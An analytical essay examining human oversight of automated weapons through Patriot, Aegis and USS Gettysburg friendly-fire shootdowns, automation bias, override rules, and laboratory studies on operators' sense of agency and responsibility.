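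An attack in Uruzgan province in February 2010 also complicates the case against intervention, because people stopped it, even though human errors had caused it. A drone crew watched a convoy for about three and a half hours. Analysts elsewhere saw children in the video and told the crew, but the warning never reached the troops on the ground who had to decide. Helicopters attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties. The pilots stopped when they noticed brightly coloured clothes of a kind that Afghan women wear.

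CNA attributes the later fall in civilian casualties to forces making more decisions before an operation. They studied normal life in the area and placed snipers in advance so they would need fewer bombs. Soldiers then had fewer decisions to make under pressure during the operation, with no apparent harm to their missions. This is the best field evidence for limiting live decisions, though it supports better preparation by people more directly than it supports autonomous weapons.

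CNA also found that drones in Afghanistan had ten times as many civilian casualty incidents, relative to their use, as aircraft with pilots on board. People flew these drones remotely, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of autonomy, but it shows what can happen when forces trust a precise weapon too much. Confidence in the drones' cameras and missiles had led forces to adopt weaker procedures.

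The study asked states to compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong people. A useful comparison would test a machine alone, a person alone and the two together on the same cases, with the same sensor data and time limit. It would count missed threats as well as wrongful attacks. There is little public evidence of this kind. Keating describes several failures by people working with AI, but doesn't say how often either would have failed alone. The US Air Force has not disclosed the score in its AI dogfights.

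A lower error rate might not save lives overall. If a machine is wrong in 1 per cent of strikes and people in 2 per cent, but the machine lets an army strike three times as many targets, wrongful strikes rise by half. A related objection, which Heller considers the most persuasive, is that weapons that reduce casualties make it easier for democracies to go to war.

### One mistake in every copy

Average error rates also don't show how mistakes cluster. Suppose a bus of an unfamiliar type arrives at each of 100 checkpoints. Each soldier has a 2 per cent chance of mistaking it for a threat, and the soldiers' errors are independent. On average the soldiers fire on two buses, and the chance that they fire on ten or more is about 1 in 30,000. If all the checkpoints instead use the same software, which has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking that type of bus for a threat, the average falls to one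 bus, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that the software fires on all 100.

An enemy can make that unlikely event much more likely with decoys. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that an enemy can also do this by corrupting the system's training data. A trick that fools one copy of the software will probably fool the others, at least until somebody notices.

The example exaggerates the difference. Copies of the same software see buses from different angles and in different light, so they won't all fail together. Soldiers' errors are not independent either, because they share training, prejudices and intelligence reports. Ramos's snipers and machine-gunners, for example, all agreed and were wrong. Engineers can also correct every copy of a program in an afternoon, which nobody can do with an army, but they have to find the fault first, and someone has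 to be able to stop the other copies while they look.

### Slowing down instead

If people judge badly in a hurry, commanders could give them more time. Heller's own evidence suggests this would help, since slow thinking is the only remedy that works. He answers that soldiers can't choose the conditions in which they fight. The military objection appears in a War Room podcast with Hill and Gerras (2024): "If we slow the AI to human speed, we're going to lose."

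That argument is convincing for a missile six seconds away, but much less so for a list of buildings. According to Keating, US forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, with the help of the Maven targeting system. One was an elementary school in Minab, probably targeted because the system held outdated data. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Commanders may have had good reasons to strike many targets at once, but buildings don't move, so someone can check what they are before a strike.

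The error in Minab seems to have entered the system before the strike, at the stage when Heller expects people to judge best. People who have time to think may still not use it to check old data. During the same war, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when the error was discovered, but the operation was slow enough for a late correction to matter.

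But more time is not enough by itself. The ship's officers in Heller's evidence had 18 minutes for each scenario, and the forces in Uruzgan had hours. The troops in Uruzgan lacked information that the analysts already had, and waiting longer would have helped only if the analysts could have reached them with it.

### Limiting the override without removing it

Evidence that people often intervene badly is a reason to restrict intervention, but it doesn't show that nobody should be able to stop the machine. In a monograph on US policy, Deveraux (2026) argues that the Pentagon should define the human judgement it expects at every stage of an engagement, instead of fixating on what an operator can do after switching a weapon on. Commanders at each level would then know what they have to decide.

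A ship's captain could restrict who may override an automatic defence, and on what grounds, in several ways.

| Rule during the action | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can intervene | Delay and mistaken vetoes | A fault continues until the ammunition or the permission runs out |
| Only one named officer can intervene | Hasty vetoes from several consoles | The officer is busy or injured |
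| Operators can veto only on information the machine lacks, such as a radio call from a friendly pilot | Vetoes based on a hunch | The information comes too late |
| Operators can stop the whole system but not single shots | Second-guessing of each shot | The ship has no automatic defence until someone restarts it |

Heller's evidence supports the three partial limits at least as well as it supports a complete ban on intervention. The officers he describes misjudged individual aircraft. A captain can take decisions about individual aircraft away from them but let them keep a switch to stop a gun that has begun firing at friendly ships. The danger of repeated errors makes the switch more valuable, especially if it also stops other copies of the same software.

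The rule about outside information makes the best use of a person, because the machine may have no way to hear a radio call from a friendly pilot. But an enemy could imitate such a call to make a ship hold its fire, so the crew needs a way to check who is speaking, and checking uses up part of the few seconds they have.

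## Can a person who is only watching step in usefully?

However long operators have to intervene, they must first notice the error and work out what is wrong, possibly after months of watching the machine work correctly. The best-documented failures involve Patriot and Aegis, whose crews have shot down an airliner and three friendly jets. In most of these cases people had a minute or more, so speed alone doesn't explain the mistakes.

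### Boredom, trust and lost practice

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the head of the US Army's air defence branch, asked how to make crews vigilant at the right moment when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls knowing at once that Vane was referring to Patriot crews having shot down aircraft they shouldn't have.

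People watching for rare events detect fewer of them the longer they watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Hawley describes sustained watching as hard, stressful mental work, and thinks it unrealistic to expect much of it through long, uneventful periods. Automation can also give operators more to watch. Although they have less to do from moment to moment, a more complex system has more components to monitor.

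The vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during long periods of monitoring, explains a missed signal on a quiet night better than it explains a mistake in battle, when an alarm gets everyone's attention. But an alarm doesn't help a crew notice that the machine raised it for the wrong reason.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction.

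Either error can come from a sensible habit. Suppose that when a system labels a track as a missile, it is wrong once in 1,000 times. An operator doubts 90 per cent of the wrong labels, but also 5 per cent of the right ones. Out of 100,000 labels, the operator doubts 90 wrong ones and 4,995 right ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of the doubts are justified. An operator will learn from experience to ignore them. Now suppose that two labels in 11 are wrong, which was the share of mistaken Patriot launches in 2003. The same operator's doubts are then justified 80 per cent of the time, but nothing on the screen shows that the error rate has risen.

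Operators also lose situation awareness, which is their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. Hawley cites considerable evidence that people who no longer control a system directly are slower to notice something abnormal and to take over. The general's "one minute of panic" was the crew scrambling to catch up. As an invented example, if a crew has a minute and takes 10 seconds to notice an alert, 25 to work out what is going on, 15 to check the machine's classification and 5 to pass on an order, it has 5 seconds left to decide. A crew that already knew what was going on would have 30.

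In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. Operators therefore have to handle the situations that were too difficult for the designers, without the practice that everyday work used to provide. Hawley thinks simulators solve only part of this problem, because the extreme situations that need a skilled person are also the hardest to train for.

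### Drivers and airline pilots

Drivers can come to trust automation quickly. Kahn and colleagues cite studies in which untrained drivers began to misuse driver assistance after using it only a few times. In another study, drivers who first used a more capable system went on to trust others that might be less capable. In 2016 Tesla's president admitted that, while testing the company's Autopilot, he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. Within weeks, a driver died while using Autopilot. He had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

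Weapon crews have training and supervisors and don't watch films at the console, so how often drivers have such lapses is a poor guide to how often soldiers would. The way trust carries over from one system to another is more relevant, because Patriot crews had a similar experience with missiles and aircraft.

The loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is a closer comparison, because airline pilots train thoroughly. Over the Atlantic, ice caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot switched off. The crew then put the aircraft into a stall, which pilots rarely experience because automation normally prevents it. A stall warning sounded among many other alerts, but the pilots didn't recognise the stall, and the aircraft crashed.

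Those pilots at least knew that the autopilot had stopped. When a Patriot labels a friendly aircraft as a missile, the system keeps running as usual and its alert encourages the crew to fire, so the crew have to discover the failure themselves.

### Patriot's automatic mode

The Army began fielding Patriot in January 1984 with two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

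Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Launching an interceptor by mistake would have mattered little in a nuclear war. Patriot works much lower, where there is more clutter and objects are easier to confuse. Early studies involving Hawley suggested that the automatic mode was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. Crews that switched it on also had few ways to influence how the computer made decisions. At first, the Army instructed crews not to use it.

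In the Gulf War of 1991, Patriots fired at Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles in engagements too fast and complex for a person to direct step by step. There were reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns, and the Army left the war with great confidence in Patriot's automatic mode. Crews who had learned to trust the machine against ballistic missiles went on to trust it to recognise aircraft, which was a different and harder task.

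In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of trouble if the Army continued this way, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army went on to use less experienced crews and train them less. After the 2003 shootdowns, a member of the Army's investigating team told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war.

### The shootdowns of 2003

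On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed the battery to fire at such a missile in self-defence, and it fired, killing the Tornado's two crew members.

The Patriot crew had "about one minute to decide whether to engage", according to the British Ministry of Defence inquiry quoted in *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024). Some accounts say they had less than ten seconds, but the inquiry is the better authority, and the shorter figure may refer only to the last part of that minute. In ten seconds the crew could have done little except agree with the system, but a minute gave them time to check why it had chosen that label, if their training had given them any reason to.

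There is also some doubt about who fired. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track. The second shootdown happened in automatic mode, so they are probably describing the Tornado, which fits the inquiry's wording. If so, the crew was in the loop and approved the machine's mistake despite having a minute to think.

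Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile. Nobody was hurt. According to Ding, pilots were already afraid of flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

After the system shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before each shot. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. About a week after the F-16 incident, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare for an engagement. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either didn't know or forgot in the rush, so the first available launcher fired.

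The ballistic missile was a false track, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. Ding explains that Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they worked close together and followed the same aircraft. As the interceptor approached the place where the missile should have been, it began to search with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

Commanders had introduced the standby arrangement to add a human decision. In practice, a routine order to get ready had the same effect as an order to fire, and nobody had to look at the track again before the launch. An operator who steps in has to know what state the machine is in as well as what is happening in the sky.

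An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight and doubts that the crew was ever certain it had fired at an F/A-18. To abort in time, the director would have had to realise that his order had caused a launch and that the target did not exist, neither of which he had expected.

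The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Approval often takes longer than the time available to intercept a ballistic missile, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war, though luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

Hawley's earlier article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the invasion. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles, and the other two (18 per cent) were of the friendly aircraft. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, apparently because he includes the F-16. With so few engagements, the underlying share of mistakes could be from about 2 to 52 per cent (the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for two in 11). This share measures how often an engagement was a mistake,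 not how often a friendly aircraft near a Patriot came under fire.

### Training or software

Hawley's team found two main causes. Designers had automated every function they could without considering the effect on operators, and crews then relied too much on the automation. Kahn and colleagues quote a description of crews biased towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Hawley put little blame on the crews, who had done what the Army trained them to do. He concluded that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

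According to Hawley's article in Armed Forces Journal, operators need several years of full-time work just to become competent, but the Army moves them to other jobs too soon. After 2003 the Army added checks to the chain of people who approve a shot, began teaching crews to question the system's classifications, and added a setting that requires explicit consent to each engagement. But Hawley reported in 2017 that the same kinds of incidents still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when a test departed from its script.

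Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, puts more of the blame on how the Pentagon buys software. Contractors usually fix the requirements at the start, and soldiers get to try the system only near the end, when it is too late to change much. Raytheon developed Patriot this way. Ding quotes Hawley's recollection that an insect could change the settings on an early set of controls by landing on it. The Army had already spent the money, so it fielded the controls anyway.

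The Army had warnings of at least two of the faults behind the shootdowns. Exercises had shown that Patriot was poor at interpreting identification friend or foe (IFF) signals, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a robust fix. Tests had also shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected this fault or told the crews about it in training.

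Ding argues that even experienced operators could not have reduced the risk much, because poor identification left them too little time and information to overrule the system. That seems too strong a claim about the Tornado. If the crew had known that Patriot sometimes mistook aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, it would have had a reason to use the minute it had. A software correction would have been better, because nobody would have had to remember the lesson under pressure. But Ding accepts that the ghost tracks were relatively hard to predict. Developers can't correct a fault they don't know about, so an alert crew may be the only protection against it.

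Operators may not be able to see a fault. In 1991 a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud that hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error had made the Patriot's tracking less precise the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to go so long without restarting the computer. An operator with a veto could not have helped, because the system had failed to shoot at a real missile.

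Ding also applies his explanation to USS Vincennes and the Iranian airliner. About four minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. The Aegis display showed the airliner's altitude but not whether the plane was climbing or descending. Operators had to compare readings from different times and work out the change in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had served on ships with earlier systems in the Vietnam War. In the 1970s he pushed for an indicator that would show whether a plane was climbing or descending, and he remembers screaming at his boss about it.

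The crew may also have looked up the wrong aircraft. In one reconstruction, Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, the number another American ship had given the airliner. Aegis then matched 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who asked about 4474 would have received a correct report of a descending military aircraft. If this is right, the crew did check the machine's data before firing, and the check made the mistake worse. The reconstruction also weakens the usual account of the Vincennes, in which people disregarded correct data from the machine.

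Designers may assume that a person will catch the faults they leave in. Boeing classified the hazards of new flight-control software on its 737 Max partly by how it expected pilots to respond if the software activated when it shouldn't. Kahn and colleagues report that pilots on three flights responded differently from one another and from Boeing's assumptions. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing was relying on pilots to correct software that it had not properly explained to them.

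### USS Gettysburg

The Navy's preference for human decisions gives more people a chance to notice a mistake, but it did not prevent the Vincennes shootdown or another mistaken shootdown in 2024.

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18F fighters that were returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first fighter's crew survived by ejecting just before the missile reached it. The second missile narrowly missed. The ship also targeted a third fighter but didn't fire at it.

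Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier's strike group, the ships and aircraft that operate with it. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. Its IFF equipment had failed repeatedly, and so had Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The people on watch didn't know that IFF wasn't working. They had taken over while the fighters were on their way back, according to the Washington Times (2025). The ship had also reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before the shots.

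The crew of Gettysburg was looking for missiles because the Houthis had responded sooner than expected to American strikes that evening. Air Force Times reports that observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship's system listed the two fighters as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship missiles.

Navy investigators wrote that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain awareness. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that they also criticised people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This is automation bias, even though people decided to fire. The crew took the lack of a friendly signal as evidence about the aircraft,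 when an equipment fault had caused it.

Officers on the carrier were supposed to provide another check. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains that the strike group works by "command by negation". The cruiser acts without asking, but the admiral or the admiral's battle watch captain can order it to stop. These officers were therefore on the loop, though they were supervising a human crew rather than a machine.

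The officers in the Gettysburg incident had much more time than a Phalanx operator has. WHRO (2025), a public broadcaster in Virginia, reports that the Gettysburg fired at the second fighter 92 seconds after firing at the first. The strike group's legal officer noticed that a supposed missile now showed as a blue track, meaning friendly. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the battle watch captain gave no order to break off or cease fire for almost five minutes.

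Other people also tried to stop the firing. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored. According to Eyer, a woman on the air defence radio circuit said that the aircraft was friendly, but not persistently or forcefully enough for anyone to take notice. An operator on Gettysburg had identified the fighter from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the computer. Eyer wrote before the Navy released its findings and relied on unnamed sources, so these details are less certain than the official ones.

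The investigators concluded that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the investigators also found that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions a lack of "forceful backup", meaning speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake.

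Hawley's objection about hindsight applies to the first shot. Several people each knew something that pointed to a friendly aircraft, but the captain needed to hear it before he fired, and he was expecting missiles. The criticism is fairer for the second shot. Even if half of the 92 seconds had passed before anyone on the carrier understood what was happening, 46 seconds would have been left to say "cease fire".

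Reports disagree about what happened to the second missile. In December 2024 Fox News reported that the Navy was looking into whether Gettysburg had switched off the missile's guidance. The Washington Times later wrote that the missile "deactivated before impact", which would suggest a successful abort. But according to the aircrew's account from the investigation, reported by Air Force Times, the pilot accelerated and the crew saw the missile's motor burn out. The missile then passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, shaking the fighter, and exploded in the water. The Navy calls it a near miss. The explosion suggests that nobody had disarmed the warhead. Someone could still have cut the guidance, since an unguided missile might also have flown past, but there is too little evidence to count this as a successful human intervention.

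Software was part of the problem on Gettysburg too. Eyer writes that the Navy delivered the ship's command software with faults it hadn't disclosed to the crew, and that IFF replies were among the messages that could get stuck. By his account, the ship automatically sends an IFF query before each shot and can't fire if it receives the correct coded reply, so this fault may have disabled the last automatic safeguard. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and the service has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident. The software faults support Ding's explanation, but sailors on Gettysburg had seen the IFF equipment fail many times, and telling the new watch might have prevented the shootdown.

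### What a minute was worth

The table compares the four shootdowns.

| | USS Vincennes, 1988 | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18C, 2003 | USS Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what misidentified the aircraft | The crew | Patriot | Patriot, through a false track | The crew, with faulty IFF |
| Who or what fired | People | Probably people, agreeing with the machine | The machine, after an order to ready the launchers | People |
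| Time available | About 4 minutes | About 1 minute | Unclear | 92 seconds before the second shot |
| What could have revealed the mistake | Altitude readings over time | Knowledge of a fault found in tests | A check of whether the missile was real | A blue track and radio calls |
| Deaths | 290 | 2 | 1 | None |

In at least three of these cases, people had far longer than the 4.5 seconds the crew had in the earlier supersonic missile example. The five-second pause that some reformers propose would have made no difference. A few more seconds help an operator who already has a reason to doubt the target, but these operators either had no such reason or could not get it to the person about to fire.

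Four disasters can't show how often supervision fails, because when an operator cancels a wrong shot, the aircraft lands normally and there may be no inquiry. Someone may have stopped Gettysburg from firing at the third fighter, for example. Kuwaiti defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, but that case would add to the evidence about supervision only if it became clear what the operators saw and whether a person or a machine made the mistake.

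Some organisations manage dangerous systems with few accidents. Hawley lists air traffic control, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers, where people stay wary even when everything seems to be going well. He thinks Patriot units fall short of this standard. The Truman strike group had one of those flight decks, but its air defence depended on a cruiser that had hardly worked with the group, and wariness on the flight deck could not make up for that lack of practice. One official in the group complained that the ships never had a chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

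Hawley also does not want people to approve every shot. When many ballistic missiles attack at once, supervising too closely can overwhelm operators, and their distrust can keep the system from firing in time. He accepts a high level of automation against such attacks, and Patriot's nine successful engagements of ballistic missiles in 2003 support his view. Aircraft in a crowded sky need more human attention. But this division of work requires the system to recognise ballistic missiles correctly. The batteries that shot down the F/A-18 were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the system had reported a missile that did not exist.

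## What watching without control does to operators

The crews in those shootdowns could have changed the outcome, but operators of faster weapons often can't. They may watch a machine succeed or fail for months without affecting a single engagement. In laboratory studies, psychologists have measured how automation changes people's feelings of control and responsibility. The evidence from combat crews comes mostly from interviews, and little of it concerns automation.

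### Measuring the feeling of control

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing an action and its effects. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, distinguish control over one's own body, which healthy people rarely doubt, from control over outside events, where the feeling is easier to disturb. On one theory, the feeling comes from the brain comparing the predicted result of each movement with the actual result. But people also feel agency when something they intended happens, even if the details surprise them. In one experiment, people felt they were controlling another person's movements when they heard instructions describing them just beforehand. An operator might therefore feel some agency over a gun that does what they expected, even without touching it.

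The simplest way to measure people's feeling of control is to ask them to rate it. But people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to give each a different rating, even if they feel the same in all of them. Many researchers therefore use an indirect measure called intentional binding, which relies on people's tendency to judge the gap between their own voluntary action and its effect to be shorter than it is.

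In the original method, a person watches a clock hand that goes round every 2.56 seconds. They press a key whenever they like, hear a tone 250 milliseconds later, and report where the hand was at the press or at the tone. Separate trials with only the key press or only the tone provide a baseline for each. Suppose that, compared with these baselines, the person places the press 20 milliseconds late and the tone 50 milliseconds early. The gap then seems to last 180 milliseconds instead of 250, so the binding is 70 milliseconds. Many later studies instead ask people to estimate the gap. The binding disappears when the movement is involuntary.

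Intentional binding is a noisy measure that needs many trials. It agrees with people's own ratings of their agency in some studies but not in others, perhaps because it partly reflects a belief that one event caused the other. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* reports that binding tracked agency when two people acted together, but not when a person acted with a computer. Weapon operators work with computers, so binding is more convincing evidence about them when their own ratings agree with it.

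### Four levels of autopilot

In the best-known experiment on automation, binding and ratings did agree. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues asked 13 people with no flying expertise to supervise a simulated aircraft (*Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, 2012). The aircraft needed a new heading when another appeared on its path. The computer always detected the conflict, but the remaining work was divided differently between the computer and the participant across conditions.

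| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Sets it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | Computer | Person | Person |
| Third | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Highest | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A message appeared 0.75 to 2.25 seconds after the command took effect, showing whether the command had resolved the conflict. Participants estimated this delay. After each block of nine trials, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

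With each step up in automation, the estimates grew longer and the ratings fell. At the highest level, participants only watched, much like an operator who can't intervene. But that level is the hardest to compare with the others, because participants had no key press to time from and used a green light and a sound instead. The other three levels are easier to compare because participants pressed the same button in each. They felt less in control when the computer chose the heading, and less still when it also set the heading, although they still gave the final command. An officer who approves a target that software has found and prepared is in a similar position.

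Automation made no significant difference to the estimates when the delay was 0.75 seconds. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs only within a certain range of delays, which varies with the task. The same effect may therefore not appear with a gun that destroys its target within a second. The sample was also small, and nobody's life depended on the aircraft.

### When assistance increases the feeling

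Automation can also make people feel more in control. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) describes an earlier pointing task in which a computer ignored people's wrong commands. People felt more agency than when it obeyed every command, presumably because they reached their targets. In another study, assistance increased people's sense of agency until the machine was doing about 90 per cent of the work. Beyond that, performance kept improving but the sense of agency fell, because people could no longer credit themselves with the result.

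Vantrepotte and colleagues then tested whether a system's reliability matters. Their analysis covered 34 people, who had to steer away from a moving cloud of dots by pressing a left or right arrow. In some trials they chose the arrow, and in others they had to press the one the computer had chosen. The least reliable version of the computer did worse than the participants on average, and the most reliable did better. In half the trials, the computer displayed a confidence level for its choice.

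When participants could see the computer's confidence, binding averaged about 184 milliseconds with the least reliable version and 121 with the most reliable. Without the display, reliability made no difference. Vantrepotte and colleagues think that people put more effort into working with a poor system, and that the display helps them judge when they need to. If so, a very reliable weapon could leave its operators feeling less in control than a mediocre one with the same controls. Operators might still prefer the reliable one, since participants rated the most reliable version 67 out of 100 for usefulness and the least reliable 45.

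Without the confidence display, binding was stronger when the computer dictated the choice (156 milliseconds) than when people chose freely (121), which fits badly with the autopilot experiment. If binding measured only agency, this would mean people felt more in control when they had no choice. Binding probably also reflects effort and other things, which makes small differences in it hard to interpret.

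### Acting under orders

Weapon operators also work in a hierarchy, which may affect their sense of agency even before a machine is involved. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, tested this in Belgium with real electric shocks. Participants sat in pairs. One could press a key to give the other a painful shock in return for a little money, or another key to give no shock. In one condition they chose freely, and in the other an experimenter told them which key to press. A tone followed each press, and they estimated the delay between the two.

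Civilian students gave longer estimates when they obeyed orders than when they chose freely, which suggests that they felt less agency under orders. Junior officer cadets gave similarly long estimates in both conditions. A second study compared junior cadets with privates and with senior cadets who had trained for about five years. Privates resembled the junior cadets, while the senior cadets resembled civilians and seemed to feel more agency when they could choose.

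Caspar and colleagues suggest that regularly taking orders makes free choices feel like obedience, and that officer training reverses this by teaching people to answer for their actions. The first suggestion is harder to accept because the junior cadets in the first study had only just started at the academy, so the army had had little time to change them. However, the researchers found no personality trait that explained the difference. The second suggestion is more plausible but also uncertain, because the study compared different people instead of following the same ones through training. The senior cadets had also had far more education than the privates.

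If the pattern is real, giving a junior sailor a veto may not make the sailor feel much in control. The captain may not feel fully in control either. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) cites a related experiment in which people felt less agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves. Supporters of meaningful human command want commanders to exercise their judgement through orders, and this result suggests that commanders would feel less agency doing so than if they acted themselves.

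### Advice from an AI

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to play drone operators. In each scenario, they decided whether to attack a group of enemies. Some scenarios had an obvious answer, but in others an attack might harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding back might expose allied troops. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without an AI recommendation. They then rated their responsibility from −100 (not at all responsible) to 100 (fully responsible).

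The average responsibility rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it. It was 73 with 15 seconds to decide and 71 with 4. Both differences were statistically significant, and in earlier work the researchers had also found that people felt less responsible with an AI. But 6 points is only 3 per cent of the scale, and participants who had an AI's advice and four seconds to decide still felt mostly responsible. Participants also still made the final decision, so the experiment measured how advice affects a person in the loop. The effect on someone who only watches could be larger.

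*Split-Second Decisions* describes a similar experiment, also with cadets and officers, in which the AI was sometimes obviously wrong. Participants became more likely to follow bad and morally questionable advice, but time pressure did not add to this effect. They again felt less responsible when they worked with the AI, but they seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when it made a mistake, which counts against the idea that people simply leave moral judgment to the AI.

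### A crash nobody could prevent

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) more closely matched the position of an operator who has a control panel but cannot save the situation. Its analysis covered 274 people recruited online, who each watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone. Thirty seconds into a video, a sound announced a problem such as strong wind, a low battery or an obstacle. Ten seconds later the picture disappeared, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose among six actions, such as flying higher or landing at once.

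A simulated AI disabled some of these actions as unsafe, leaving participants six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the first nine trials, the action that would save the drone was always available. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever they chose, although some of the actions looked reasonable.

People with only one available action felt less responsible for the last crash than people with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. People with one action also felt they had done less to cause the crash and understood less about it. Participants did not hold the developer more responsible to compensate. It is unclear whether they blamed the AI more, because the paper's abstract reports no change while its results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

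The most useful result for weapon design is that participants who had a choice felt more responsible than those who could see they had none, even though no option could have saved the last drone. Their sense of responsibility followed the number of options on the screen. Faas and colleagues told participants after each trial why the drone had crashed, and many may have assumed that another button would have worked. A weapon operator whose stop command comes too late could easily make the same assumption.

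The participants had no training as overseers and risked nothing but an imaginary parcel. The size of the effect therefore says little about soldiers.

### Frustration

There is little direct evidence that crews of automated weapons feel frustrated when they want to change something and can't. Participants in the delivery-drone experiment filled in a questionnaire about whether they felt "irritated, stressed, and annoyed", but the paper does not report their answers.

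The closest evidence is *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same 274 people. It measured autonomy, the feeling of making one's own decisions, on a scale from 1 to 7. After the first video, people with one available action scored about 0.45 points lower than people with six. After the ninth, before the crash that nobody could prevent, the gap was about 0.9. The gap in how meaningful they found the work grew from 0.3 to 0.7. Both gaps grew within a session of about 40 minutes. Over a deployment, they might keep growing or level off as people got used to the job. The groups did not differ in how much fun they had.

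The same paper describes loan officers whose job had shrunk to typing data into an AI system and telling applicants its decisions. Some began to manipulate the data to get the decisions they wanted. People who can't influence a decision openly may look for another way. A weapon crew that did the same, for example by entering a false identity for a track, could affect every rule that used that identity.

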